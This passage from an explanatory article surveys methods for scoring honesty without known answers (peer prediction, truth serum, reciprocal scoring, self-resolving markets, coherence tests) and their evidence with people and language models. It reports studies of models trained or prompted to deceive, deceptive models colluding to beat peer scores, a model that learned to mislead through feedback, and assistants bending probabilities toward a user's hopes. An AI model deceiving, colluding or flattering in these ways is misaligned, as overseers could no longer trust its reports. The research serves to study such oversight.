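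Small groups weaken this advantage. If specialists initially think a flaw is as likely as not, the rule chooses "yes" when more than 20% of the group says "yes". With 12 specialists, it will miss a real flaw 25% of the time and report a nonexistent one 11% of the time. That is still far better than a majority vote, which would miss a real flaw 96% of the time.

The rule can also pick the wrong answer in a large group if people misjudge what others think. Suppose 5% of respondents believe a false rumour that a laboratory faked a safety test. The other 95% have never heard it and predict that almost nobody will believe it, which brings the average prediction to 2%. Because 5% is more than 2%, the rumour is surprisingly popular, and the rule selects it as the true answer. The rule can't distinguish a minority with better evidence from a minority with a shared mistake, because both groups are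 larger than predicted.

Respondents could also manipulate the result if they knew how the scorer would use it. Someone who wants "yes" to win can answer "yes" and predict that few others will. The prediction score penalizes this, but the penalty may be small compared with what she gains if an assistant's developer acts on the result.

### Honest reports and true claims

The theorems are about whether people report what they read, not whether the reading is right. In the running example, two honest reviewers with independent evidence both read "true" on 10 claims in every 100. Each gets the highest score in the mutual-information table on all 10, whether the claim is true or false, but on average only 6.4 of the 10 are true.

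Reviewers who make the same mistakes score even better. Suppose a scorer unknowingly uses two copies of the same assistant, which always reach the same reading and are right 80% of the time. Because their answers predict each other perfectly, their average mutual-information score is 0.57, over 40 times that of two independent reviewers who are just as accurate. Assistants from different developers won't match this closely, but they may still share some errors, and an assistant that had noticed a shared error would lose points by saying so.

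Scoring answers against other answers guarantees honesty only from respondents who want the best expected score, as with any proper scoring rule, and who also expect the others to be honest. Qiu and colleagues argue that training models on these scores would push them towards honest answers, but a model trained this way learns to match whatever its peers do. In one of their tests, deceptive participants outscored honest ones once half of the group was deceptive.

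## Does scoring answers against each other work on people and on language models?

Scoring answers against each other has made people more honest in some experiments and less honest in another. With language models, it has helped tell truthful answers from deliberately false ones, sometimes better than an AI judge. But nearly all of that evidence comes from questions with known answers. Models also often make the same mistakes, and comparing their answers can't reveal those.

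### Asking psychologists about their own misconduct

In 2012, Prelec and two colleagues published a survey that used the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predict. They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at major US universities, and 2,155 responded. The survey asked the psychologists whether they had ever used each of ten questionable research practices, what share of other psychologists had, and what share of those would admit it.

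The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't pay people according to their scores. Instead, they told one group that they would donate to a charity of each respondent's choice and would give more for more truthful answers. They didn't explain the formula, but they linked to the article that describes it. They told the control group only that they would make a donation.

| Practice | Admitted by the control group | Admitted by the truth-serum group |
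|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Claiming to have predicted an unexpected finding | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early because the desired result had appeared | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Admissions were higher in the truth-serum group for nine of the ten practices, but only two differences, for stopping early and for claiming to have predicted a finding, were significant after correcting for ten comparisons. Excluding data falsification, the average admission rate rose from 33.0% to 36.6%. The truth serum had more effect on practices that respondents thought harder to defend, which people have most reason to lie about, although this pattern was weaker without falsification.

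Nobody knows how many of the psychologists had done these things, so the researchers had to assume that more admissions meant more honesty. The formula may also have contributed little to the effect, because respondents never saw their scores. The promise that lying would cost a charity money could have been enough. Other surveys suggest that the wording matters more than the incentive. A survey of German psychologists, which used different questions and a different definition of prevalence, found that fewer than 10% had left measures unreported. An Italian survey that repeated the original questions found 47.9%.

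### Claiming to recognise things that don't exist

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, used questions that let them detect false answers. They gave 117 students a list of 60 names and terms, such as brands of alcohol, films and world leaders, and asked which ones they recognised. Twenty of the items were invented. Some students earned 25 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to lie. Some earned money based on their truth-serum scores, and saw after each item how much their answer had earned.

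| Payment | Real items recognised | Invented items "recognised" |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 58% | 24% |
| Flat fee plus 25 cents for each item recognised | 77% | 55% |
| Truth-serum score | 54% | 13% |
| Truth-serum score plus 25 cents for each item recognised | 56% | 16% |

The truth serum roughly halved the false claims and almost cancelled the effect of the bribe, while the students claimed to know nearly as many real items as before. An earlier experiment with 133 people had similar results.

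In both experiments, the researchers had told participants that the scoring rewarded honesty. To see whether the payments alone would work, they paid 27 more people the same way without any explanation. These people claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% for people paid a flat fee and 13% for people who had the truth serum explained to them. The 27 people also made fewer false claims towards the end of the list, so they seem to have learned from the payments that exaggerating didn't earn them more.

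The method has two weaknesses that matter for AI. First, it can't correct a sincere mistake. Even with truth-serum payments, 54% of the students claimed to recognise the invented grammatical term "interjunction", probably because they were thinking of "interjection". Second, the scores depend on other people being honest. In the earlier experiment, some people had earned a bonus for claiming to recognise items, and their pay didn't depend on truth-serum scores. When Weaver and Prelec calculated those scores for them, claiming to know an invented item scored better on average (+0.23) than denying it (+0.08), because so many people exaggerated that the lie became more common than the group had predicted.

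### When payment makes people less honest

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran what they describe as the first controlled online experiment on a peer-prediction method. Paid workers played a game in real time over many rounds, and their rewards depended on how their reports compared with those of other players. The researchers used a statistical model to infer each player's strategy from their choices.

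The players learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, even in versions of the game where some of the uninformative outcomes were unattractive or no longer stable. When the payments didn't use peer prediction, most players told the truth consistently. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when telling the truth takes people about as much effort as playing strategically.

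The two sets of results are compatible because the experiments differed. Weaver and Prelec's participants had a reason to exaggerate and answered separately, whereas Gao and colleagues' players had no reason to lie until the payments gave them one, and they could adapt to one another round by round. Training AI models on peer scores would be more like the repeated game, because each model would adjust to the others' answers over a very large number of rounds.

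Researchers have proposed more than 25 methods for rewarding truthful answers without knowing the truth. Evidence that these methods change what people say is limited and generally weak, partly because most of them are too complicated to explain to participants.

### Testing peer prediction on language models

Developers can train language models directly on the scores, so the models don't need the formula explained to them. Qiu and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this so far.

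Each round has a source, a target and an expert, all of them language models. If the expert gives the target's actual answer a 10% chance before reading the source's answer and a 30% chance afterwards, the source scores ln(0.30/0.10) = 1.10. If a misleading answer from the source lowers the chance from 10% to 5%, the source scores −0.69. The participants take turns as source and target until every pair has been matched, and a participant's score is its average as a source. A participant doesn't know which role it has when it answers.

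In practice, an answer is several hundred words of reasoning, and the expert calculates the probability of the whole text. The expert first receives three other questions with both participants' answers, to learn how each usually responds.

The researchers assembled 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, from mathematics and medicine to law and philosophy. They had the correct answers to all of them, but used these only to check the results. They then ran an experiment in four steps:

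1. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate.
2. They collected answers from four copies of the original model, one of which had instructions to deceive.
3. An expert with only 135 million parameters, about 60 times smaller than the participants, scored the answers.
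4. They trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score.

Training on the peer scores recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on marks from an AI judge, a model that reads an answer and rates it directly, recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. Peer-prediction training had little effect on a model that hadn't first learned to deceive, so the experiment shows that the method can undo damage but not that it makes an ordinary model more accurate.

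### Small experts and large judges

The researchers also tested whether they could use the scores, without any training, to tell honest participants from deceptive ones. An AI judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times larger than the judge. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it generally worked better with a larger size gap.

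Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out the answer alone, so a witness's testimony barely changes what she expects. A weaker juror relies on the testimony, so a truthful witness helps her a lot and a lying one misleads her badly. The gap between the two witnesses' scores is therefore wider with the weaker juror.

The advantage varies, though. The researchers tried 36 combinations of expert and participant, in which an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered the same questions. Depending on the combination, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of the questions, with a median of 69%, where chance would give 50%. The median rate is enough to compare two assistants over a long series of questions. If the questions were independent, an honest copy with that rate would score higher on most of a set of 25 about 98% of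 the time. But the score on a single claim is wrong too often to settle whether that claim is trustworthy.

The scores predict whether an answer is correct less well than they predict whether a participant was told to deceive. The table gives the correlation between answers' scores and their correctness, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The participants in this test were language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

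| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction beat the judge with small models but lost to it with large ones, and the largest judge beat every version of peer prediction. Qiu and colleagues correctly say that comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome makes these correlations look low, but that doesn't explain why some of them are negative. Peer prediction therefore seems most useful when nobody has a judge comparable in ability to the models being tested, which is the situation its designers had in mind.

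How well the scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. When the researchers averaged scores and accuracy within each subject, the correlation was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology and 0.75 in physics. It was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where participants that scored better tended to be less accurate. The researchers suspect that models start from more similar assumptions in the sciences. If so, the method may do badly on questions about AI alignment that experts dispute, where starting assumptions differ most.

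### What "honest" means in these experiments

In most of these experiments, an answer counts as honest if the model had an ordinary prompt, and as deceptive if the model was told to write something false but very convincing. Another model then removed any sentence that gave the deception away. A confidently wrong answer to an ordinary prompt therefore counts as honest, and the researchers didn't measure whether any answer matched the model's own estimate.

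One test used a model whose deception was closer to what might arise in practice. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had trained it on human feedback and found that it learned to mislead people without being told to. When Qiu and colleagues compared its answers with those of the model it was built from, smaller experts again detected the deception better than larger ones.

Collusion is a harder problem, and the researchers acknowledge that their theorems cover only a participant that lies alone. They tested groups of four with one, two or three deceptive participants. With two, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when the expert had 7 billion parameters, but not when it had 360 million. With three, the results for the smaller expert were mixed. However, the deceptive models in these tests were only following the same instruction separately. Models that had agreed on a false answer would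 presumably be harder to catch, because their answers would predict one another much better.

Models that exchange messages can also come to agree on something false without any plan to deceive. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how eight models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, changed their stated confidence in a claim after hearing another model's opinion, across 73,080 exchanges. Some models drifted slightly towards believing a claim with every exchange, whether or not it was true. In simulations of 10,000 models that followed the measured patterns, the drift accumulated, and for four of the eight models the whole population became confident of false claims. This evidence comes from simulations and from models that are small by current standards. Still, a scorer should collect every answer before the models can discuss the question, because afterwards their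 agreement may come only from the discussion.

### Labels that predict one another

Qiu and colleagues point to a related method, Internal Coherence Maximization, which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues published in 2025. It uses one model instead of several. The model labels a set of claims true or false, and a search procedure changes the labels to make each one as predictable as possible from the others while avoiding contradictions. Developers can then train the model on the resulting labels, without any human marking.

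On tests of checking mathematical solutions and recognising common misconceptions, this training worked about as well as training on the correct labels. But Wen and colleagues describe two limits. The model has to see many labelled examples at once, so the method can't handle long texts. The method also draws out only concepts that are already natural to the model. For example, it couldn't discover an arbitrary, invented preference for poems that mention the sun.

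The second limit matters more for research claims. Labels can predict one another because they are all true, but also because they all follow some other pattern the model has learned, such as what experts in the field usually say. If experts are wrong about a group of related claims, the labels that match their opinion could be the most predictable.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Scoring answers against each other works best when respondents make independent mistakes, but language models' mistakes are correlated. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers. Shashwat Goel and colleagues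 reported the same year that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

Agreement is weaker evidence when the answers share the same mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) gave the same problems to four models from different developers, none of which saw the others' work, and took the most common answer. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, that answer was right 70% of the time, compared with 43% for the most common of 32 answers from a single model. When Liu held panel size and members' accuracy equal, a panel of different models still beat one model answering repeatedly, so agreement helped because the models made different mistakes.

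But the mistakes weren't very different. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different developers. Liu's formula uses these correlations to make predictions for a whole panel, and assumes that some questions are harder than others for every model. The table applies the formula to yes-or-no claims that each of four models judges correctly 70% of the time.

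| Panel | Correlation of errors | All four right | All four wrong | Chance that a unanimous panel is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with independent errors (hypothetical) | 0 | 24% | 1% | 97% |
| Models from different developers | 0.47 | 48% | 11% | 81% |
| Models from the same family | 0.52 | 50% | 13% | 80% |
| One model asked four times | 0.68 | 57% | 18% | 76% |

With the correlations Liu measured, unanimous agreement among four moderately reliable answers raises the chance that they are right from 70% to about 80%. If their errors were independent, it would make them almost certainly right.

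How often a unanimous panel is right also depends on the form of the question. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so models that get it wrong will usually disagree. On 500 problems from a mathematics benchmark, a unanimous panel was right 99.5% of the time. On graduate-level science questions with four options, Liu's figures imply that the panel was unanimous on 26 of 198 questions and wrong on 6 of those. On a general-knowledge test with up to ten options, a unanimous panel was wrong about 30% of the time. A research assistant's claims about alignment methods are often yes-or-no, and two models that are both wrong about such a claim always give the same answer.

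Liu found that the shared mistakes on the science questions came from conventions that every model had applied. For example, the models all reported a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use, although the question called for a different one. Training on the same textbooks or the same alignment papers could easily produce this kind of error.

The surprisingly popular rule can't correct a panel whose members all make the same mistake, because it works only if some respondents know the answer. On the six science questions that all four models got wrong in the same way, the rule had no correct answer to select.

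Suppose an assistant says a training method will keep much stronger models honest, and its answer gets a high score against three other assistants. The score shows that its answer shares information with theirs. That information could be good evidence about the method, or it could be an optimistic assumption from papers that all four models learned from, and the score would be the same. If only one assistant had noticed that the assumption was wrong, it would still have no incentive to say so. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group, so that no assistant can be sure it is the only one to know something. They suggest the same remedy for collusion, but describe it as a heuristic and not a robust solution.

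## How are questions that will never be settled put to forecasters?

Peer prediction scores a reviewer against a colleague who may know no more than she does. On questions that no event will settle, organisers can sometimes score forecasters against a better reference, such as the combined forecast of a separate group, the last forecast in a market, or the results of testing a few randomly chosen claims.

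### Predicting another group's median

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing forecasters with strong track records into two groups that don't communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median. If that median is 55%, someone who said 70% gets a penalty of (0.70 − 0.55)² = 0.0225.

Her best report is therefore the median she expects, which may differ from her own belief. Suppose everyone starts at 50% on whether a training method will keep much stronger models honest, and each person's reading of the evidence is right 70% of the time. A forecaster who reads "true" is now 70% confident. If the other group is large and its members don't share their readings, its median will be 70% if the claim is true and 30% if it is false. She expects

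0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%

and does best by reporting that. If the other group has a dozen members who pool their evidence, its median will usually end up much nearer 0% or 100%, and her best report rises to about 66%. The more the other group knows, the closer her best report comes to 70%.

Karger and colleagues therefore recommend large teams that share information freely. In their example, a forecaster finds a useful article in a language few people read. If each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding it too, the team will miss it only 0.5% of the time, so she has little reason to ignore it.

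Lazy agreement, which is also a stable outcome in peer prediction, is harder to prevent. Karger and colleagues show that it can't last if forecasters know that at least one of them will always do the work and all expect careful work to lead to the same answer. They also suggest hiding who is on which team, so that friends can't coordinate.

### How well reciprocal scoring worked

Karger and colleagues first tried the method on questions whose answers would become known. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. One group could win prizes for coming close to the outcomes and another for coming close to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. In a control group, the prizes went to randomly chosen members. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the control group's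 average, so more negative numbers are better.

| Group | Error of the best guess | Error of the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lot | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching the outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| The superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The two groups with accuracy prizes did not differ significantly in the accuracy of their best guesses (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. People also gave a range of five values from low to high, and the reciprocal group did slightly worse on this than the group scored on outcomes (p = 0.03). The measure used for the range is poor, though, because it adds up the squared distances from the outcome to all five values, which rewards people for narrowing their range towards their best guess.

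A more serious limitation is that these people weren't in two groups predicting each other. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that participants may have assumed the superforecasters were much closer to the truth than they were themselves. The superforecasters were competing for prizes by trying to match the outcomes, so the truth still influenced the scores through the panel, which couldn't happen on a question that never settles.

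A second study did use two teams, each of about a dozen proven forecasters. In the summer of 2020, they predicted each other's estimates of US COVID-19 deaths, with and without each of 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. But their agreement on the ranking didn't make their forecasts of total deaths accurate. The forecasters' combined median was about 280,000 deaths in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021, whereas the actual figures were 379,000 in 2020 and 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Nobody can check the estimated policy effects directly. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and the other seven said they sometimes hadn't.

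### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasts of human extinction are also hard to reward, because nobody can collect a prize afterwards. If organisers can pay a forecaster only when extinction doesn't happen, someone who gives it a 5% chance does best by reporting 0%. Lehmann describes the same incentive for an employee whose firm asks her to forecast its bankruptcy. Philip Tetlock and two colleagues argued for using reciprocal scoring on such questions in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022).

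The Forecasting Research Institute used the method that year in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other sources. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that most of the prize money was for persuading others, forecasting intermediate events such as a small pandemic, or guessing what other people would guess, rather than for predicting extinction itself.

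A participant can win that last prize by knowing what other people think, so it rewards her for understanding the opposing case but gives her little direct reason to report her own estimate honestly. There is some evidence that people who are good at guessing others' forecasts are also more accurate about near-term events, but it is unclear whether this holds for long-range ones. The Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts against outcomes only for the 38 short-term questions that had settled, out of 172.

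### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) presents a prediction market that doesn't need a known outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a small, fixed chance of ending. The last forecast is then used in place of the outcome for scoring, because the last trader has seen all the others.

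Each earlier trader earns money for moving the forecast towards the final one. If the forecast before hers was m, hers is q and the last is r, she earns

r × ln(q/m) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − m))

For example, three traders might forecast the claim about the training method in a market that starts at 50%. Each trader's reading is again right 70% of the time. The first reads "true" and says 70%. The second reads "false", which exactly cancels the first reading, so she says 50%. The third says 70% if she reads "true" and 30% if she reads "false", and the market ends.

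| Trader | Forecast | Earns if the third reads "true" | Earns if the third reads "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 0.082 | −0.257 |
| Second | 50% | −0.082 | 0.257 |
| Third | 70% or 30% | Flat fee | Flat fee |

The second trader thinks both columns are equally likely, so she expects to earn 0.087 by being honest. Before anyone else has traded, the first trader expects to earn 0.082.

The weakness is that a trader's own forecast influences the answer key. Suppose the first trader is 70% confident, but the others can't tell whether she has stronger evidence that would justify 90%. If she says 90% and they believe her, the final forecast will average 87%. She then expects to earn 0.305, nearly four times as much as by being honest. Srinivasan and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a trader who is 49% confident does better by saying 99%.

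The proposed solution is to have enough traders follow each trader that their evidence outweighs any exaggeration in her forecast. In this example, a trader no longer gains by saying 90% once 11 others come after her. The market should therefore pay the last 11 traders a flat fee, so the three-trader version can't score anyone. To score 20 traders on average, the organiser would end the market with probability 1/31 after each forecast. Each trader then has a 70% chance that the final forecast will determine her earnings, and because she doesn't know when the market will end, she has a reason to be careful.

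Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is stable under five assumptions:

- All traders are rational, don't mind risk, and know this about one another.
- They share a common prior.
- Different readings lead to different forecasts, so later traders can work out what earlier ones saw.
- The readings are independent once the truth is fixed.
- Every reading carries at least some minimum amount of information, and none is overwhelmingly strong.

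The fourth assumption would be the least likely to hold with AI traders, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Eleven copies of one assistant would together add only one independent reading, which couldn't outweigh an exaggeration.

Other outcomes are also stable. If every trader repeats the previous forecast, nobody after the first can gain by deviating, but they all earn zero, which is less than honest traders expect. A version that scores each trader against whoever comes a fixed number of steps later is much worse, because traders who alternate between 0% and 100% can earn unlimited amounts. This is one reason to use a single final forecast. But *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) calls the final trader "extremely powerful" and expects that such a market would be difficult to open to everyone. Someone who rejoined under other names could steer the final forecast towards her own earlier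 one.

*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes settling the question with evidence that traders submit. In a market on which of two AI models is better at some task, for example, traders could submit test questions as well as bets, and the models' answers to those questions would decide which model wins. Traders would then influence the result by choosing the evidence, so a trader's beliefs about the result should depend on what she plans to submit.

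### Checking a few answers at random

If the truth is merely expensive to find, the organiser can find it for a few questions. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still gives forecasters an incentive to be honest even if their forecasts are unlikely to be scored. Someone forecasting whether ten studies will replicate should be honest about all ten if each has some chance of being repeated.

The organiser still has to decide what to pay for the answers she doesn't check. She could pay a flat fee or use peer prediction. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) found in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that peer prediction can weaken the incentive to be honest, rather than strengthen it as one might expect.

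Suppose half the claims are true. A reviewer who studies a claim judges it correctly 80% of the time, while one who doesn't is right half the time. The effort of studying a claim is equivalent to losing 0.006 points. The reviewer earns one point for each correct verdict on a claim the organiser checks, and a flat fee for each unchecked claim. Studying therefore gains her 0.3 points on average per checked claim. If the organiser checks one claim in fifty, her average gain per claim studied is 0.3/50 = 0.006 points, just enough to make the effort worthwhile.

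If the organiser instead awards a point for matching a colleague on each unchecked claim, reviewers can all follow some irrelevant cue, such as whether the claim's title is long or short. They then match every time, whereas honest reviewers match only 68% of the time. For honest work to earn everyone more points than following the cue, the organiser has to check 53% of the claims. Dasgupta and Ghosh's method of subtracting chance agreement doesn't change this figure, because the cue varies from claim to claim.

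Gao and colleagues explain that peer prediction can only motivate people as a group. When everyone else follows the cue, a reviewer who does the work loses the reward for agreeing, and the checks have to make up for that loss. With a flat fee, other people's answers don't affect her pay, so the checks only have to make up for her effort. The fee also gives a stronger guarantee, because honesty is her best choice whatever the others do.

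The proof requires following the cue to be stable and to pay more than honesty when there are no checks and work takes no effort. Gao and colleagues show that this holds, under mild conditions, for every peer method they knew of that works with three or more people and without advance knowledge of their accuracy. They had already used the flat-fee version to have students grade one another's work in a large class over three years, and found that it worked.

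### A draw of one claim in fifty

Suppose a research group wants an assistant to forecast 500 claims, each stating that a particular training method will pass a particular honesty test on the group's next model. The assistant might give one claim a 70% chance of being true. The group can run only ten full tests, so it would fix the wording and the tests, record all 500 forecasts, and only then pick ten claims at random to test. If the assistant knew in advance which ten the group would test, it would have a reason to be honest only about those.

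If an assistant is 70% confident in a claim but reports 90%, its expected Brier score on that claim, once drawn, is worse by 0.04. Because one claim in 50 is drawn, the expected loss before the draw is only 0.0008 per claim, but the group can compensate by making the reward 50 times larger.

The draw is much less useful for measuring how good the assistant is. It takes 520 settled questions to tell a forecaster who says 70% from one who says 60%, so the group would need 26,000 forecasts and would have to pay for 520 full tests.

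Some claims can never enter the draw, because they are too dangerous to test or because experts have no agreed way to settle them. If a claim predicts a catastrophe and comes true, there may be nobody left to score it. The original claim that the method will work on much stronger models can't be tested until such models exist, so the group can enter only a substitute claim about its next model.

An assistant can usually tell from the wording whether a claim could be drawn, so the draw gives it no reason to be honest about claims that couldn't be. Training on the drawn claims might make it more honest about the others too, but the draw can't show whether it has.

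### Trials with AI forecasters

No one appears to have published a trial of a self-resolving market with AI traders. Srinivasan and colleagues call empirical tests the most important next step. The trials of reciprocal scoring and random checks described above involved only people, and it isn't clear whether anyone has tried either method with AI forecasters.

The nearest experiment is in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which had language models trade in a prediction market. In one version, three traders had six rounds to work out whether a company's profits, which depended on its sales in three countries, would exceed a threshold. The experimenters had fixed the answer in advance, so it didn't have to come from the market.

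## What do contradictions between an assistant's probabilities reveal?

Contradictions show that at least one of the probabilities is wrong, and they set a minimum size for the error, even if nobody ever learns the answers. If an assistant gives an alignment method a 70% chance of working and a 45% chance of failing, the two add up to 115%, which is 15 percentage points too high. At least one of them must be off by at least 7.5 points, but the contradiction doesn't show which one.

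A scorer can find such an error using only the assistant's answers and the logical relations between the questions, without waiting for an event or convening a panel.

### De Finetti's theorem

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti linked coherence to betting in 1937. Suppose the assistant has to buy or sell tickets that pay a dollar if a claim is true, using its stated probabilities as prices. Someone could sell the assistant one ticket on the method working and another on it failing for a total of $1.15. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the seller will owe a dollar and is certain to gain 15 cents.

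A Dutch book is a set of bets that wins whatever happens. De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

If the probabilities are coherent, every ticket's price equals its average payout under those probabilities, so any combination of bets breaks even on average and can't win in every case. To show that incoherent probabilities do allow a sure win, write each possible outcome as a list of 1s and 0s: (1, 0) if the method works and (0, 1) if it fails. The coherent probabilities are the weighted averages of these lists, which here form the straight line between the two points. The assistant's answer, (0.70, 0.45), lies off that line, on the side where both prices are too high, so the bettor should sell both tickets. In general, she can work out what to buy and what to sell from the direction in which the stated probabilities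 differ from the coherent ones.

Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that, because the theorem works in both directions, a set of answers that passes this test contains no contradictions that another test could find. Checking only a few rules of probability doesn't give the same guarantee. Suppose an assistant gives a method a 45% chance each of failing, working partly and working fully. Any two of these figures are compatible because they add up to 90%, but all three add up to 135%. A scorer who compares them only in pairs won't notice the contradiction.

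A bettor could win any amount by raising her stakes, so her profit is meaningful only if the total stake is limited. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) define the arbitrage profit as the most a bettor can guarantee per unit staked, where buying or selling a one-dollar ticket counts as one unit. The 15 cents in the example came from two tickets, so the arbitrage profit is 0.075. They also prove that this figure equals the size of the smallest adjustment that would make the answers coherent, where an adjustment's size is the largest change to any single probability. Here, that adjustment lowers 70% to 62.5% and 45% to 37.5%.

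A computer can find the best bets with a standard method called linear programming, but the work grows with the number of possible outcomes. Ten unrelated yes-or-no claims have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and 30 have more than a billion.

### A sure profit from three forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar tested language models on the next day's return on a share, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. In one particularly incoherent case, the stated probabilities were 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0 and 0.3833 for a return between 0 and 1, which add up to 0.7833, but the stated probability for a return between −1 and 1 was 0.8167. A bettor can buy the two separate ranges and sell the combined one, staking a third of a unit on each.

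| Bet | Paid or received at the start | If the return is between −1 and 0 | If it is between 0 and 1 | If it is anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a third of a ticket on −1 to 0 | −0.1333 | +0.3333 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy a third of a ticket on 0 to 1 | −0.1278 | 0 | +0.3333 | 0 |
| Sell a third of a ticket on −1 to 1 | +0.2722 | −0.3333 | −0.3333 | 0 |
| Total | +0.0111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payouts cancel in every case, and the bettor keeps 0.011 per unit staked. Nobody can trade at a model's stated probabilities, so the profit only measures the contradiction.

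### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

The full study covered 100 stock-days (each a share on a particular date) from August to December 2025. For each one, Andrews and Sarkar gave the model the share's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, such as "in the lowest range" or "not in the lowest range". The model gave a probability for each event in a separate session, so it couldn't see its earlier answers.

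Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B because early trials suggested that it was unusually coherent. Its average arbitrage profit was 0.0021, and the profit was at least 0.01 on 6 of the 100 stock-days. The model gave its answers to four decimal places, so rounding could explain a profit of at most 0.00005.

Across 15 models, the average profit ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. On an average stock-day, at least one of Mistral's probabilities was therefore wrong by about 20 percentage points or more. The models differed far less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 were distinguishable by coherence but only 32 by Brier score. Coherence is therefore a much quicker way to tell two models apart, though they may not differ in how much they know.

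The rankings by arbitrage profit and Brier score largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This is encouraging, but next-day returns are almost unpredictable. If the scaled returns followed a standard bell curve, a forecaster who knew only that would expect a Brier score of about 0.205, in the middle of the models' range. The Brier scores therefore mainly reflected whether the models could state a sensible spread of probabilities, a skill close to coherence itself. Judging claims about alignment methods depends more on knowledge of the subject, so the correlation could be much weaker there. Some models' training data also ended after the period tested, which may have affected their accuracy.

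Contradictions increased when the questions had more logical links. Adding joint questions about two shares, such as whether both would fall in particular ranges, raised the average arbitrage profit by 0.0024. Adding questions cannot lower this profit, so the researchers also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely they were linked. The more closely linked sets were still less coherent, by 0.0010 for two shares and 0.0021 for two days.

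### How the wording changes the result

When GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 events in one prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared, and what remained was about the size of the rounding error. This doesn't show that it had a coherent view all along, because a model that sees all the options together can make its numbers fit by simple arithmetic, as *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out. The paper also reports that coherence across separate questions is correlated with correct answers. A user who wants a usable set of forecasts should therefore ask for them together, while a scorer who wants to test the assistant should ask for them separately.

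Irrelevant remarks made the separate answers much less coherent. The researchers added one of seven notes from the person asking, and most of these notes raised the arbitrage profit significantly, in some cases about tenfold. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" had an effect. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and one in which the person admitted knowing little about forecasting but guessed "around 70%".

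Suppose a model moves its answers a tenth of the way towards whatever number the user mentions. When the user mentions no number, it gives an event 40% and the opposite event 60%. When both prompts include "around 70%", the answers rise to 43% and 61%, which add up to 104%, so they can't both be right. An assistant that tends to encourage its user would produce a similar contradiction by giving too high a chance both to "the method will work" and to a hopeful claim that is incompatible with it.

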